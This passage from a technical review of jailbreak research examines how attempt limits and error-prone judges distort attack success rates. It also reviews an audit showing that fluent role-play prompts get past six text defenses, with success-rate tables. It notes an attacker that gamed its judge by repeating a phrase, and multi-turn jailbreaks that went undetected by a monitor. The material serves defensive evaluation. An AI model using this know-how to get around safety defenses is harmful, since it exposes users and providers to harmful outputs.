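Better attacks also need fewer tries. Hughes's team added to the picture a passage that another model had refined to work with many requests. Matching the success rate of 6,000 ordinary tries then took 353 tries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 327 on GPT-4o and 3 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. A limit of 1,000 tries would stop much of the ordinary attack but little of the improved one. A provider's limits also don't protect open models, which attackers can run on their own machines.

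A threat model should state how many tries an attacker gets, and a defense's designers should report attack success rates at several limits. Otherwise, rankings can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues compared two text attacks on Vicuna, which succeeded 64% and 32% of the time under their original settings. When each was limited to five answers per request, the weaker attack's success rate rose to 66% and the stronger one's fell to 16%. The change also removed four of the stronger attack's five starting points, which may have contributed to its drop.

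### Judges that make mistakes

A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries, just as they do over several attacks, and there can be far more tries than attacks. Even if a judge wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000, with independent errors, 7,200 tries per request would give a perfectly safe model a reported attack success rate of about 51%.

Nguyen and colleagues found a large effect from repetition alone when they sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests, unchanged, just 100 times each. A keyword check for refusals counted all fifty requests as successful, while a language model using more detailed criteria counted half. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Many of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal. Repetition still exposed some harmful answers, since the model had refused all fifty requests when each was tried only once.

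Hughes and colleagues reviewed every answer that their judge flagged, which makes their rates more believable. The procedure could also undercount successful attacks, because a false alarm ended the attempts on that request. After the review, the request counted as a failure, even though later attempts might have worked.

An attack trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge instead of defeating the defense. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against StruQ, another injection defense, it learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. The score rose because the target model tended to copy the phrase, which revealed nothing useful about the defense.

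Judges can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so its measured success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

### When a search fails

A search may miss an attack that exists because it was too short, started badly or used a poor scoring method. In the contest, people succeeded on all nine scenarios where the search attack had failed. Nasr and colleagues think that more parallel runs would also raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

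They recommend that designers try to break their own defenses by hand and make them easy for others to attack. For a defense that cleans or captions images, this would mean letting people upload images and see both the cleaned version or caption and the final answer. Those people could then tell whether a failed attack failed because the defense removed its content or because the model received it intact and refused.

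## An audit of what six text defenses assume

Some jailbreak defenses have a mathematical guarantee, which holds only for attacks that meet a stated condition. Others have no guarantee but still rely on attacks having a particular property, such as looking like gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) lists what six text defenses assume about attacks, predicts what would happen if each assumption were false, and tests the predictions with fluent jailbreak prompts. The study used no images, but several of these defenses resemble image purification because they disturb the details of an input while trying to keep its meaning.

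### Six defenses and their assumptions

Most of these defenses were originally tested against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to tune a string added to a harmful request. The string usually looks like nonsense. Pratap and colleagues used semantic attacks instead, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios written in ordinary sentences.

| Defense | What it does | What it assumes about attacks |
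|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, answers each copy and takes a vote | Changing a few characters breaks them |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left | Deleting the added text exposes a plainly harmful request |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides random words, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote | Filling the gaps removes the attack but keeps the meaning |
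| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt several times and takes a vote | Rewording breaks them |
| Perplexity filtering | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | They contain improbable text |
| Sequential monitoring | Checks a conversation after every turn | Harmful intent shows before the harmful answer |

The researchers ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local computer, without the moderation that commercial services add. They compiled 100 single-turn prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, Discord and research datasets. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its decisions. The researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results.

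Of the study's 13,800 records, 6,000 come from a separate test of multi-turn conversations and 3,000 come from running the perplexity filter at five thresholds. The total therefore overstates the evidence about single-turn prompts. Most single-turn comparisons rest on 100 prompts per model.

### SmoothLLM and fragile strings

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG's strings stop working if a few characters change. Their defense has three steps.

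1. It makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful.
3. If more than half are harmful, the user gets one of the harmful answers. Otherwise the user gets a safe one.

GCG succeeded 98% of the time on one open model and 51% on another. SmoothLLM lowered both rates to below 1%.

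The guarantee applies to strings that are k-unstable, which means that the attack fails if at least k characters of the string change and works if fewer do. In that case

chance of a safe answer = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here α is the chance that one altered copy gets a safe answer, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including an added string of about 96. Replacing 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters. If 8 changes to the added string are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.8, and a vote over ten copies gives a safe answer about 99% of the time. But when α is well below one half, voting makes a safe answer less likely. At α = 0.3, a ten-copy vote gives a safe answer only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy.

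The whole text of a role-play prompt carries the attack, with no added string to break, so k is the number of characters that would have to change to make the text unintelligible to the model. People and many models can still read "Ple4se tell me a sto%y abkut a dragon", although about a tenth of its characters are wrong. If k is larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM changes, no altered copy breaks the attack and α is 0. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally that k may not exceed the number of changed characters, so the theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to such a prompt.

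The condition is too strict even for GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that GCG's success rate on Llama 2 declined gradually as they changed more characters. Their fitted curve gives about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They therefore propose a guarantee that allows a small share of altered prompts to succeed. They also tested PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in fluent prose until a version succeeds. PAIR's success rate generally declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

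SmoothLLM can still protect against attacks that fall outside its guarantee. In tests by Robey and colleagues, it cut PAIR's average success rate on four models from 53% to 21%, including from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 82% to 47% on Vicuna. Pratap and colleagues found no such benefit. Newer models may be better at reading misspelled text, or prompts that PAIR wrote for one model may be more fragile than prompts that people share because they work widely. Neither study tested these explanations.

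### Erase-and-Check and the filter behind it

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erase-and-Check, which screens a prompt before any model answers it. A safety filter reads the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, removing up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defense blocks the prompt.

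Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request. After 20 deletions, the filter sees the original request. So for any added text s of at most d tokens,

share of prompts P + s blocked ≥ share of original prompts P that the filter flags

This guarantee is strong because it covers every possible s, including one from an attacker who knows the defense. One version of the filter flagged 92% of the harmful test prompts and another flagged 100%, so at least those percentages remain blocked whatever the attacker adds within the limit.

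The guarantee depends on the filter recognizing the request once the added text is gone. If a role-play prompt has no separable attack text, P is the whole prompt. Deletions are then unnecessary if the filter recognizes the prompt, and may not help if it doesn't. The 92% and 100% are therefore weak evidence about such prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured them on plain requests of 8 to 33 tokens, while the prompts in the audit averaged about 400.

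If a prompt starts with a story and ends with the harmful request, deleting from the end removes the request before the story. Another version of the defense deletes blocks from anywhere in the prompt, but a 400-token prompt contains about 80,000 blocks. Checking them all would help only if one deletion left a plain request behind.

Pratap and colleagues predicted that deleting more text would not change the attack success rate. It was 13.16% whether they deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. They also correctly predicted that the shortened versions in each of the 1,800 records would be either all safe or all unsafe.

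However, one result doesn't fit Erase-and-Check as published. In 283 records, every version was labeled unsafe, yet the study counts 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defense missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the version, the defense should have blocked all 283, since one flag is enough. The label may refer to the model's answers instead, but the paper doesn't say.

### Perplexity filtering

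Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each word a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000, so a filter can block most of them with a threshold. But fluent prompts score about the same as ordinary text. In the audit, the perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records at any threshold tested, and lowering the threshold further would have blocked many harmless prompts. The filter's designers had warned that it doesn't catch jailbreaks written by people.

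A fluent role-play prompt needs no tuning to get past a filter that scores the prompt in short stretches. Getting tuned strings past the filter is harder. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that only 20% of attacks tuned to look more natural got past it.

### Success rates with and without the defenses

The table shows the percentage of single-turn prompts that drew a harmful answer. It omits Qwen 3.6 because its rate was 0% throughout, but the means include it.

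| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | OLMo 3.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.33 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15.17 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20 | 43 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 13.16 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.66 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 16.00 |
| Perplexity filtering | 11 | 52 | 1.2 | 5 | 0 | 11.53 |

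The study emphasizes Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. The researchers suspect that random typos disturb the wording that triggers Phi-4's refusals. Voting alone could also raise the rate, because it turns a prompt that usually works into one that nearly always does. Taking a vote over ten unaltered copies would separate the two explanations. The rise may also be due to chance, since its p-value is about 0.03 and the researchers made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

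The evidence that a defense helped is stronger. Self-Denoised Smoothing cut Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, a drop that remains significant after such a correction. The researchers had predicted that the model would rebuild the attack when it filled in the hidden words, since the surrounding story suggests what is missing. That could have happened on Phi-4, where the rate rose from 24% to 36%, though the rise was not statistically significant, but it doesn't describe Granite. The researchers dismiss the defense as adding noise, even though it halved the number of successful attacks on Granite.

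Earlier results make some benefit plausible. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) ran PAIR directly against defended versions of Vicuna in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. The model resisted 28% of attacks with no defense, 42% to 56% with SmoothLLM and 58% to 68% with Self-Denoised Smoothing, depending on how much text each defense altered. Self-Denoised Smoothing's guarantee covers only word replacement in classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, so it does not explain the protection against PAIR.

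Semantic Smoothing, which *Blind, Not Weak* tested as SemanticSmooth, had the highest mean, at 16.00%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) presents it as a defense against many types of jailbreak. The audit's result is plausible because a faithful rewording of a role-play prompt keeps the role-play. But rewording can defeat attacks that depend on an exact format, such as the code attack in *Blind, Not Weak*.

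The defenses can't have caused some of the other changes. Erase-and-Check and perplexity filtering only block prompts, so neither can make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise have refused. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% with perplexity filtering. The 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the software differed from the published defense, or something else changed between the runs.

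This also affects the mean for Erase-and-Check, which makes the defense look as if it did nothing. The rates for Phi-4 and Granite fell by a total of 17 points, while those for DeepSeek, Gemma and OLMo rose by a total of 16. If the filter did not cause the rises, it may have stopped some attacks after all. The researchers count 11 cases in which a defense made a model less safe, and five involve one of these two filters.

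### Separating the defense from the model

Four of the six models gave no harmful answers to the single-turn prompts even without a defense, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show a benefit from one. As with GPT-5 Mini and the fixed attack earlier, a 0% rate on the other four models is not evidence that a defense works.

Pratap and colleagues describe those four models as refusing all 100 prompts, but the judge only recorded whether an answer was harmful. The one prompt the paper prints in full sets up a role-play and asks for a short acknowledgment. A model could agree to it without giving any harmful content.

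The attacker in this study didn't adapt to the defenses. The failures are therefore more serious, since copying a public prompt takes little skill, and the successes are less reassuring, since adaptive search has beaten most of the text defenses it was tried on. Granite's 28% might not hold against an attacker who knew that the defense hides and restores words.

The study also didn't run GCG as a control. Testing GCG's tuned strings on the same six models would have shown whether each defense worked under the conditions it was built for. Without that test, it can be hard to tell whether a defense failed because its assumption was false or because it was implemented incorrectly. The researchers didn't measure how often the single-turn defenses interfere with harmless requests either, so their results can't show whether the drop on Granite would justify that interference.

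For the multi-turn test, the researchers spread each harmful goal over four turns and ran the sequential monitor with a stopping rule they chose themselves, because the original method doesn't specify one. Jailbreaks succeeded in 42.10% of conversations. The researchers warn against comparing this with the single-turn rates, although their own table lists it as 28.8 points above the undefended mean. They report no multi-turn rate without the monitor, so the figure doesn't show what effect the monitor had. The figure also includes 306 conversations in which the monitor raised an alarm.

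The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so an alarm did not indicate that a jailbreak had succeeded. The models' single-turn results did not predict their results in these conversations either. DeepSeek's jailbreak rate rose from 0% on single prompts to 75.7% over four turns, while OLMo's reached only 5.0%.

### How far the parallel with images goes

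The text defenses resemble image purification partly because some of them were adapted from image defenses. SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Self-Denoised Smoothing, by Ji and colleagues, adapts a version that also cleans each noisy copy before classifying it, and replaces the image cleaner with the language model itself.

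Like purification, these methods can work if the attack is more fragile than the content. A few wrong letters ruin a GCG string but leave a sentence readable, whereas a role-play prompt tends to keep working as long as its meaning survives. This reasoning applies to both text and images, and the audit's mean success rates for SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing are consistent with it.

The audit's success rates don't carry over to images. Robey and colleagues caution that their method isn't directly comparable to image smoothing, which protects a single label, because a chatbot can give many acceptable answers. A typical guarantee for an image classifier covers every change below a certain size, whereas SmoothLLM's condition is stated in characters. Purification can also make small print illegible, and a defense that changes one letter in ten has no close equivalent to this effect. To measure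 the effect on images, researchers would have to print prompts like these in pictures, check that the model can still read them after purification, and compare success rates with and without the purifier.
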